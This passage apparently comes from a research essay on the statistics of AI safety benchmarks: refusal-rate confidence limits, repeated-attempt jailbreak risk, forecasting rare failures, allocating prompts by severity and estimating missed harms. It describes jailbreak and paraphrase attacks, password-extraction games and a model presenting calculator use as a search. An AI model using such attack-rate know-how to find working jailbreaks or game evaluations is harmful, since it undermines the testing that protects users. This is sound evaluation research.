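|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
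| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A perfect score on AdvBench's 520 requests is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of a perfect score on a list of 299 requests. For a model that fails 0.001% of the time, the list would need nearly 300,000 requests to bring that chance below 5%.

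Comparing two models takes even more requests. A tester would need about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails 0.5% of the time and another 1%. Kaur puts the chance at about 19% with HarmBench's 400 text requests.

### Similar requests count for less

These calculations assume independent requests, but benchmark lists contain many near-duplicates. A standard correction replaces n with an effective sample size,

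n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of requests in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Suppose the 56 chemical and biological requests came in seven groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective number would be 56 ÷ 4.5, or about 12, and the upper limit would rise from 5.2% to about 21%.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent trials is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 15%. Both methods give a limit about three or four times as high as the simple calculation does.

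Sampling several responses to the same request creates a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, cites a finding by Miller (2024) that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one ninth as much data. Testers also need to make clear what they are counting. Anthropic reported four failures among 328 prompts for Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't tell from this how often a user would receive a harmful response.

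### No limit for unlisted harms

The upper limit applies only to requests from the same source as the list. A model might fail on just one kind of request, which the list almost never includes but real users send constantly. A perfect score therefore limits r(m, L, none) but not r(m, U, none), the failure rate in use.

Setting a limit for unlisted harms requires an assumption about transfer, such as that the failure rate on unlisted harms is at most k times the rate on listed ones. The limit from 398 refusals is then k × 0.75%. Under the level claim, k is about 1. But in the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues, the virtue-ethics model failed about 44 times as often on chemistry and biology as on the harassment it had trained on. With k = 44, the limit would be 33%. Nobody has published a value of k for a leading model and expert biology, so any limit is partly a guess.

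*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with what happened after release. The OpenAI team had a new model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave in real use. They compared these predictions with ones from a fixed set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

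GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had perfect scores on a fixed set of challenging prompts about extremism. In real use, the rate of prohibited extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The 0.8 figure is based on only a few conversations, but the fixed set couldn't have detected a change at rates this low. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of those cases, and the simulation predicted it in 12.

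Even the simulation can't measure very rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the team could expect to notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least 0.00286% of them. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, so it would very likely include the ten the team assumed its audit would need. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

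The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real product, which a larger sample would not fix.

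### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A perfect score on 398 HarmBench requests puts the upper limit on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at 0.75%. If p is that high, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

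This calculation assumes that every request has the same 0.75% chance of success. The same average could also mean that 0.75% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case repeating a request would not change the result. Real models fall between these two cases. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this by sending five small open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks.

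| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B look almost equally safe when each request is tried once, but not when it is tried 10,000 times. Some of the harmful responses counted in the repeated attempts may be judging errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would record at least one false success on about 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts each. The figures are therefore better evidence that repetition matters than of the exact size of its effect.

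It is possible to predict the effect of many attempts from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, then for larger N

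R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the distribution. Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the 60% that have not yet succeeded by (0.1)^0.3, or about 0.5, so the predicted success rate is 70%.

On 159 HarmBench requests, predictions of jailbreak success rates over 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that any request that failed 100 times would never succeed, was off by 12.04 points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a beta-binomial method predicts better than standard fits when data are limited.

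Feng and colleagues found that rankings can also change with the number of attempts. One attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A ranking of models based on single attempts can reverse too. In tests by Angell and colleagues, the order of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reversed after about 1,000 responses per request.

### Why the best attack matters more than the average

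An attacker can look for prompts that work instead of choosing them at random. Suppose 999 of 1,000 prompts never work and the other works 90% of the time. The average success rate is 0.09%, and someone who tried 100 prompts at random would have about a 9% chance of success. But someone who found the effective prompt, or got it from someone else, would succeed 90% of the time. The worst-case claim is about this maximum, which the average hardly reflects.

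Even an ordinary rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to get past safeguards. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective paraphrase. If a list included only the original wording, the model would almost certainly refuse the request.

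Nobody could measure a chance of one in eight million by asking the question a few thousand times. The team instead used importance sampling. They drew k responses from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then estimated the original model's risk as

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce x. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, it counts for one thousandth as much. The method can estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and direct sampling can't easily confirm the smallest estimates.

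### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely the best attack in a large set of prompts is to succeed, using a much smaller set in which every attack may have failed. Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show the behavior. Two prompts that each failed once may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 1% and one in a billion, and a pass or fail result discards this difference.

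Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The highest value among n prompts will usually be somewhere near Q(n). To estimate it, the team converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for such things as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

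where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The team fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extends it to rarer prompts.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In an invented example, Q(100) is 0.0001 and Q(1,000) is 0.001. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The next values are 2.25 and 1.69, so the best of 10,000 prompts should work about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2%.

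To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

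A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was even larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. In most of these errors, both probabilities were very small, so even a large ratio between them may make little practical difference.

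Most of the tests measured the chance of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which takes less computation than estimating the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that the small set and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. A line fitted to requests about fraud and harassment can forecast the worst request on those topics, but it gives no reason to expect the same line to hold for virology. The tests also extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a list of 400 requests to 100 million would take more than five.

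### Later tests of the forecasts

The same method did worse on real prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The researchers used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

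There are mathematical reasons why a forecast of rare failures based on a small set of prompts can be wrong. Random noise affects every forecast and usually makes it slightly too high. If the true curve bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. But if the set lacks a rare and especially risky kind of prompt, the forecast will tend to be too low, possibly by a lot.

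Schwarzer and Niekum tested this last problem with a game in which the goal is to make a model reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimized attacks, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the sample contained none, the fitted line described only the ordinary prompts. If scores on common prompts contain little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can do much better. A general list of harmful requests has the same weakness if it includes no expert biology.

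The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold in the password game but only about threefold on the toxic WildChat prompts. It also depends on having training prompts of the rare kind, or at least similar ones.

Angell and colleagues report better forecasts. They used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. Their test was easier, because the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first, and the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both.

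*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare responses by searching in stages instead of extrapolating. The first stage finds, say, the most extreme 10% of responses. The next finds the most extreme 10% among prompts that produce responses like those. Multiplying the shares gives the overall probability, so three such stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1%. The paper tests the method on overlong and repetitive responses rather than harmful ones, and the estimates vary substantially with the source of the prompts. It describes the results as reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

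### A list can still refute safety

One confirmed harmful answer within the attacker's stated budget disproves the worst-case claim for that kind of harm, which no number of refusals could prove. It also sets a lower limit on the failure rate. With one failure in 398 independent requests, the 95% lower limit is 1 − 0.95^(1/398), or about one in 7,800. If a developer needed a rate below one in a million, that single failure would be strong evidence that the model's rate is too high.

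One failure is stronger evidence than a perfect score only when the failure rates being compared are low. Kaur compares how well each result distinguishes a failure rate of p from a rate half as large. With 520 requests and p at 0.1%, a perfect score multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54, so the failure is more informative. With p at 1%, a perfect score divides the odds by about 14. One failure also favors the lower rate in that case, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. The two results are equally informative when p is about 0.13%. Below that, one failure is stronger evidence, and many catastrophic failures may well be that rare.

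Someone should still check and reproduce the failure, since judges make mistakes. The subject of the request also matters, because a harmful answer about defamation does not refute a claim that the model is robust to requests about pathogens.

A failed attack by experts can be stronger evidence that a model is safe than a long list of refusals. Kaur imagines a hypothetical team of testers that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A model would have to refuse about 4,400 listed requests in a row to provide equally strong evidence that it fails on 0.05% of requests rather than 0.1%. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be much weaker evidence.

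An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has carried out one trial, not 100. To find out how often such a trial succeeds, the team has to try the same methods on a model known to be unsafe. Developers often have such models, but they almost never publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether an expert failed because the model was robust or because the expert's methods rarely work.

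## How to sample a space of harms

Survey researchers can estimate how millions of people will vote from about a thousand interviews because they define the population, divide it into groups, and decide how many people to interview in each. A benchmark designer can sample harmful requests in much the same way, but the task is harder because there is no full list of harmful requests to sample from, and some people who make such requests will adapt to whatever the test covers.

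### Defining the space

One way to define the space of harms is to collect what laws and companies already prohibit. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* did this with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. Its taxonomy, based on a manual reading of every line, has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The refusal benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 has prompts for all 314.

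Drawing the list from existing policies gives wide coverage and a documented reason for every item. But a policy records what an institution has chosen to forbid, which may not be what is most dangerous. The team left out responsible scaling policies, in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks such as biological and cyber misuse, because it wanted prohibitions it could compare with binding law. Some categories, such as undermining national unity, come mainly from Chinese rules, and the paper says that enforcing rules like these amounts to censorship. A model could therefore score worse on such a list for answering a question it should answer. Policies also change quickly. President Trump revoked one of the main American sources, a 2023 executive order, in January 2025.

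MLCommons, which also made the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, used a standards committee to define the hazards in AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that was open to anyone, although most members were researchers and engineers. The group agreed on 12 hazards and wrote down what a response to each may and may not contain. For example, a model may describe a biological weapon but may not help someone create one. These definitions let different people grade the same response consistently.

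A committee that needs broad agreement tends to choose harms that everyone recognizes and to keep its categories simple. AILuminate puts hacking under nonviolent crimes, along with theft, fraud, drug offenses and threats. It groups chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons into one hazard, "indiscriminate weapons". These choices are reasonable for a general chatbot test, but a single score for all these weapons can't show whether a model handles requests about biological weapons poorly.

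Threat models are better for catastrophic domains. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what they would need. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) considers where a model is deployed, who poses the threat and which capabilities would help them. It sets a "red line" at an unacceptable outcome and a "yellow line" at a concrete scenario that could lead to it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Meta takes a similar approach, starting with an outcome, such as an automated attack that compromises a well-protected company network, and working back to the capabilities a model would need. Prompts based on such a scenario are more likely to measure uplift, because the scenario shows where an attacker would need help.

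Threat models are limited to the harms their writers think of. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that most tracked two to four areas of risk, usually without explaining why they left out others. None committed to a process for finding new areas. Good threat models also take a lot of expert work. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed its yellow line for biology and chemistry, and said stronger claims would need more detailed threat modeling.

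Records of real use can show how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest combining them with benchmark results:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of AIR-Bench's self-harm prompts and 84.8% of its sexual content prompts, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also over 100 times as common in the WildChat conversations (5.93% compared with 0.05%). Multiplying each category's failure rate by its frequency gives about one failure on self-harm and 900 on sexual content per 100,000 conversations. The paper's figure for sexual content is lower, which doesn't match its own inputs. The calculation assumes that AIR-Bench's prompts resemble what people ask within each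 category, which probably isn't quite true.

Real records are much less useful for catastrophes. Nobody has recorded a pandemic caused with the help of AI, so a list weighted only by past frequency would contain no prompts about one. Careful attackers hide their purpose, or use downloaded models that send no records to anyone. Records of detected misuse also partly reflect what the detector was designed to find.

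These sources have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. A designer could take ordinary harms from policies and standards and catastrophic ones from threat models, and use records to estimate how common the ordinary requests are. The designer should also state what the benchmark leaves out, which was done for only 34% of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed.

### Dividing it

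The way a designer divides the space of harms can determine the score. In the AIR 2024 taxonomy, 72 of the 314 detailed categories combine a privacy violation with a type of data, and 60 combine a form of discrimination with a protected characteristic. If a benchmark had the same number of prompts for every detailed category, 42% of its prompts would concern privacy or discrimination. If it had the same number for each of the 16 second-level categories instead, 12.5% would. Neither percentage is based on how much these harms matter compared with others.

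Survey statisticians call the groups strata and try to put similar cases in the same stratum. For harmful requests, this means grouping those a model is likely to handle in the same way. Biology needs its own stratum if the developer runs a biology classifier, because the model's failure rate there may be very different from its rate for explosives or radiological weapons. Cyber misuse also needs its own stratum. If AILuminate's 1,000 prompts on nonviolent crimes were spread evenly over the six kinds of crime in its definition, only about 167 would concern hacking, and they would barely affect the category's score.

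Within a domain, it helps to divide requests further by wording and by subject, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does. But 11 harms, two styles of wording, three levels of expertise, ten languages and 11 attacks make 7,260 combinations, and one prompt for each would give very little information about any of them. A designer can instead draw combinations at random, making sure that every harm, language and attack appears often enough to estimate its overall effect.

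### Allocating prompts by severity

Many benchmarks give every category the same number of prompts. This works well for comparing categories, but it gives a poor estimate of total harm if failures in one category are much worse than in another.

Let p_h be the failure rate in category h, n_h the number of prompts, and w_h a weight that reflects how much harm one failure causes and how often people make such requests. The severity-weighted failure rate is

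R = Σ w_h p_h,

and the variance of its estimate is

Σ w_h² p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ n_h.

Adding one prompt to a category reduces the variance by about w_h² p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ n_h². With a fixed total, the best allocation is the one where an extra prompt would help equally in every category, since otherwise moving a prompt from one category to another would improve the estimate. This gives

n_h ∝ w_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

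Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. It gives more prompts to categories that matter more or whose outcomes are harder to predict. The table uses invented weights and failure rates to allocate 1,000 prompts.

| Category | Weight | Expected failure rate | w√(p(1 − p)) | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harms | 1 | 10% | 0.30 | 24 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5% | 2.18 | 175 |
| Biological | 100 | 1% | 9.95 | 801 |

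Biology gets about 80% of the prompts even though the model rarely fails there. In this example, R is 0.1 + 0.5 + 1.0, or 1.6, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.39. A more conventional list with 900 everyday prompts, 80 on cyber and 20 on biology would give a standard error of 2.24, which is larger than R itself.

One objection is that the weights are judgments. Nobody can show that a biological failure is 100 times as bad as an everyday one, rather than ten or 1,000 times, and the choice of weight makes a large difference.

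| Change to the example | Everyday | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 175 | 801 |
| Biological weight of 10 | 86 | 627 | 286 |
| Biological weight of 1,000 | 3 | 21 | 976 |
| All weights equal to 1 | 486 | 353 | 161 |
| Biological failure rate of 0.1% | 53 | 386 | 560 |

The objection is correct, but it also applies to ordinary benchmarks. Averaging 24 requests about defamation with 24 about weapons gives the two topics equal weight. Few benchmarks discuss this choice. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 gave a principled reason for the levels. Company frameworks offer little help in choosing weights, since none of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues examined includes severity or probability scores for its risk scenarios.

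A designer who is unsure whether the biological weight should be 10 or 100 can choose a value in between. A weight of about 32 would give 53 everyday prompts, 387 on cyber and 559 on biology. The standard error of R would then be 11% higher than with the ideal allocation if the right weight were 100, and 14% higher if it were 10. A rough estimate of severity is therefore enough to allocate the prompts. The final score, R, is more sensitive to the weights because it changes in direct proportion to each one, so the designer should publish the separate failure rates and let others apply their own weights.

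Including exposure in the weights can also change what a comparison means. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on conversations about teenagers' mental health and set its severity weights with experts' help. For suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because ChatGPT has a much larger share of users. The burden estimate could help a regulator decide where to look first, but a school choosing between the two models should assume the same number of conversations for both.

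The formula gives no prompts to a category whose expected failure rate is zero, which would be a serious mistake if that expectation came from a few dozen refusals. A designer can run a small pilot first and, where the model refuses everything, use the upper confidence limit on the failure rate instead of zero. Every category should also have a minimum number of prompts. With only 24 everyday prompts and a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error for that category is about 12 percentage points, which is too wide for anyone interested specifically in everyday harms.

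Cost also matters, since a virologist's time is expensive. If a prompt in category h costs c_h, the rule becomes n_h ∝ w_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)) ÷ √c_h. All else equal, a category whose prompts cost 25 times as much as another's should get a fifth as many prompts.

### Writing the prompts

If several independent groups write the prompts, any one author's habits have less influence. MLCommons hired three suppliers for AILuminate, and each wrote roughly a third of the prompts for every hazard. The suppliers had to write new prompts, and 15 volunteers checked samples of 30 to 50 prompts for realism.

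The suppliers wrote prompts from the perspective of two types of user. A "naive" user asks for something harmful directly, and a "knowledgeable" one adds a simple cover story, such as being a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues say that neither type represents an expert adversary who keeps adapting to the model's responses. So even with 1,000 prompts on weapons, the benchmark doesn't sample requests from the people most likely to succeed in building one.

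A language model can draft prompts quickly, but it may not identify the questions that would help an attacker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all 179 prompts in FAR.AI's *ClearHarm*, which cover biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The designers asked for requests that were strictly harmful rather than dual-use, so the list leaves out technical questions that might pass for ordinary research. They also encouraged the model to use the same mix of grammatical forms in each category, which is worth copying because it makes a difference between biology and cyber less likely to come from phrasing.

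For catastrophic domains, specialists should write the prompts or at least revise them. They know which steps are difficult, which information is already in textbooks and how a colleague would phrase a question. They should also write the scoring rules, since a judge without their expertise may not notice that a confident answer is useless or that a vague one contains the detail the requester was missing. Two specialists should grade some of the same answers independently, because experts disagree about what counts as dangerous.

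Each harmful prompt should have a benign counterpart that uses similar language, as in *FORTRESS*, to catch over-refusal. The counterparts are most informative when they are close to the harmful prompts. For example, a question about vaccine research tests a biology filter for over-refusal much better than a question about baking bread.

Designers should also avoid choosing prompts based on how models respond to them. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark chose its seeds, or unmodified prompts, this way. The team ran about 12,000 AILuminate prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. It ranked these by how many models responded safely and took the top 75 in each hazard, from which two reviewers chose 24 that were clear and easy to rework. This is a good way to find requests that a jailbreak might affect, but it pushed every hazard towards a similar failure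 rate, because requests that exactly two of the 12 models answered unsafely would rank highest. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't a random sample of each hazard.

### Crossing harms with attacks

If a benchmark used one jailbreak for weapons and a different one for fraud, nobody could tell whether a difference in the results came from the harm or the attack. Testing every attack with every harm separates the two effects. The MLCommons benchmark does this and reports failure rates by hazard and by attack type.

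The results suggest that the choice of attacks can matter more than the choice of harms. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses varied from 14.8% to 22.7% across the 11 hazards and from 12.0% to 35.7% across the types of attack. A benchmark with carefully selected harms but only one jailbreak would have missed the larger source of variation. These rates are averages over eight models from known attacks, so they don't show what a skilled attacker could find.

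Crossing seeds with attacks makes a benchmark much larger without adding new harms. Combining 24 seeds with 11 attacks gives 264 prompts for a hazard, but the 11 versions of each seed are all requests for the same thing. If the correlation between their outcomes were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 264 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5), or 44. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent on new seeds than on more versions of the old ones. MLCommons plans to enlarge its seed sample for this reason.

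### Predicting a category that was left out

A designer can test how well a list predicts unlisted harms by treating one of its own categories as unlisted. In a leave-one-category-out test, the designer hides the results for category c, predicts them from the other categories, and then compares the prediction with the real result:

error(m, c) = |predicted r(m, c, A) − actual r(m, c, A)|.

The designer repeats this for every category and reports all the errors. The simplest prediction for a category is the average of the others, which is the simplest form of the level claim.

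Maple and colleagues publish enough data for a rough version of this test, but only for all eight models combined. In the table, the prediction for each hazard is the average of the other ten, and the last row covers all 11.

| Hazard | Plain, predicted | Plain, actual | Jailbreaks, predicted | Jailbreaks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 12.0% | 1.6% | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 11.8% | 3.6% | 18.7% | 17.9% |
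| Child sexual exploitation | 11.7% | 5.2% | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| Hate | 10.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 21.8% |
| Sexual content | 10.2% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
| Average error | 5.8 points | | 2.4 points | |

For plain requests, the failure rate for weapons predicted from the other hazards is more than three times too high. Models refuse the most serious requests more reliably than the average request. With jailbreaks, the prediction is off by less than one point. These models seem to have extra protection against plainly worded requests about weapons, but jailbreaks seem to remove most of it.

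A better test would probably favor the level claim less than this result does. Combining the models hides differences between them, since one model's unusually high rate can cancel out another's low one. All eight models are open-weight, and MLCommons ran them without the biology or cyber classifiers that protect many commercial systems. Seed selection made the hazards more alike, and each plain result comes from only 192 responses.

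The automated judge is also a problem. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged far more than 18.65% of all responses to jailbreaks. Its accuracy must depend on the kind of response, so it could also differ between hazards.

A more convincing test would report errors for each model and leave out related categories together. If a designer removes biology but keeps chemistry, the same classifier may cover both, making the prediction look more accurate than it would be for a new kind of harm. The test should also report errors as ratios, because predicting a 1% failure rate when the true rate is 3% is an error of only two points but means three times as many failures as predicted. To show that the general list adds information, the prediction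 has to beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that every model has the average biological failure rate of the other models tested.

Even then, the measured error is likely to be lower than the error on unlisted harms. The categories in one benchmark share authors, a format and a judge, while an unlisted harm may differ in all three. A designer can make the test harder by holding out a category written by specialists and predicting its results only from categories written by other people.

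### Estimating what the list has missed

A leave-one-category-out test can only use harms that somebody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (81%) tested only known risks with predetermined prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected, and two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

An open-ended search can provide an estimate of how much it has missed. Suppose a red team, a group that tries to make a model fail, reports 500 independent findings, and the designers sort them into types. If 60 of the findings are of types that appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding is of a new type is

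N₁ ÷ N = 60 ÷ 500 = 12%,

where N is the number of findings and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing.

The estimate can be justified by removing one finding at a time and checking whether its type appears among the other 499. The 60 one-off findings have no match, so each would have been new to a team that had seen all the rest. If the next finding resembles a random one from the set, it has about a 12% chance (60 in 500) of being a new type.

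The estimate doesn't show how many types remain or how serious they are. The missing 12% could consist of three fairly common types or thousands of very rare ones. A designer can account for severity by adding up the weights of the one-off findings instead of counting them. If 58 of them have a weight of 1 and the other two, both about biology, have a weight of 100 each, the expected weighted harm from new types is (58 + 200) ÷ 500, or about 0.52 per finding. More than three-quarters of this figure comes from two reports, so it is very uncertain, but it correctly directs attention to biology.

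The method assumes that the findings are independent, that future findings will come from the same distribution, and that the designers sort findings into types consistently. Counting every misuse of biology as one type will produce few one-off findings, while counting each organism separately may produce many. The designers should therefore define the types before they look at the results.

Red teams often break the first assumption because testers share successful ideas. This produces many similar findings and makes the search look more complete than it is. If the organizers pay extra for novelty, testers will avoid known types, and the estimate will be too high for ordinary use.

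Adversaries violate the second assumption. Once a developer fixes the known types of failure, attackers look for others, so the share of successful attacks that are new could be close to 100%, whatever the earlier estimate was. An attacker may also have skills that the whole red team lacks. If nobody on the team knows virology, the 500 findings may contain no one-off reports about virology, and the estimate will not reflect that gap. An estimate of 12% is useful evidence that the search should continue, but an estimate of 1% would not show that the model is safe from a specialist who took no part in the search.

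### Keeping prompts private and current

MLCommons draws AILuminate's practice set and its confidential official set at random from the same pool, and publishes 10% of the practice set so that outsiders can see what the test is like. It withholds the details of its automated judge, because a developer could otherwise use the judge as a filter and get a perfect score without making the model perfectly safe.

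Testing a commercial model can expose private prompts, because they pass through the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to store them. Maple and colleagues give control over data retention as one reason for testing only open-weight models at first. Without an agreement about logging, testers of commercial models have to treat every prompt as partly exposed after its first use.

MLCommons therefore keeps a reserve of unused prompts that it can rotate into the official set. The reserve prompts can also reveal overfitting. Suppose a model fails on 3% of 1,000 old prompts and 7% of 1,000 new ones from the same pool. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about two points, so the model has probably learned something specific to the old prompts. The comparison works only if the designers set aside the new prompts at random in advance. If they wrote the new prompts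 later, those prompts might be harder.

A benchmark also has to add new kinds of harm as models gain abilities. This makes progress hard to track, because a worse score could come from a worse model or a harder list. To tell which, testers can keep some prompts the same across versions and rerun older models on the new list. They could use item response theory to choose a short set of shared prompts, which would measure change efficiently but not represent the whole space of harms.

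Prompts from red-team findings were selected because a model failed on them, so adding them to the main list would raise that model's measured failure rate. It is better to use a finding to define a new category and have writers produce new prompts for it without seeing how any model responds.

### Publishing catastrophic items

A list of expert prompts about biological weapons could be dangerous even without answers, because an attacker could learn from it which steps specialists consider difficult and which questions are worth asking. Benchmark designers should therefore be least willing to publish these prompts, even though they would make the benchmark most informative about catastrophic misuse.

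Results can be hazardous too. A table showing that a particular model is weak on biology helps a buyer avoid it and helps an attacker choose it. MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged its material by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered:

- how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be
- whether the information has legitimate uses
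- whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

For weapons, it published only the average across all eight models and doesn't expect to give more detail. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organizations that respond to abuse, so it plans to publish those results once it has reliable margins of error.

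FAR.AI has been more open, publishing results by domain for named models. Both policies are defensible, and the better choice depends partly on whether anyone can fix the weaknesses that the results reveal. The developer of a commercial model can improve its safeguards before the results appear, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Withholding the domain results can also do harm, because a buyer who sees only an average may choose a model with a dangerous gap in its safeguards.

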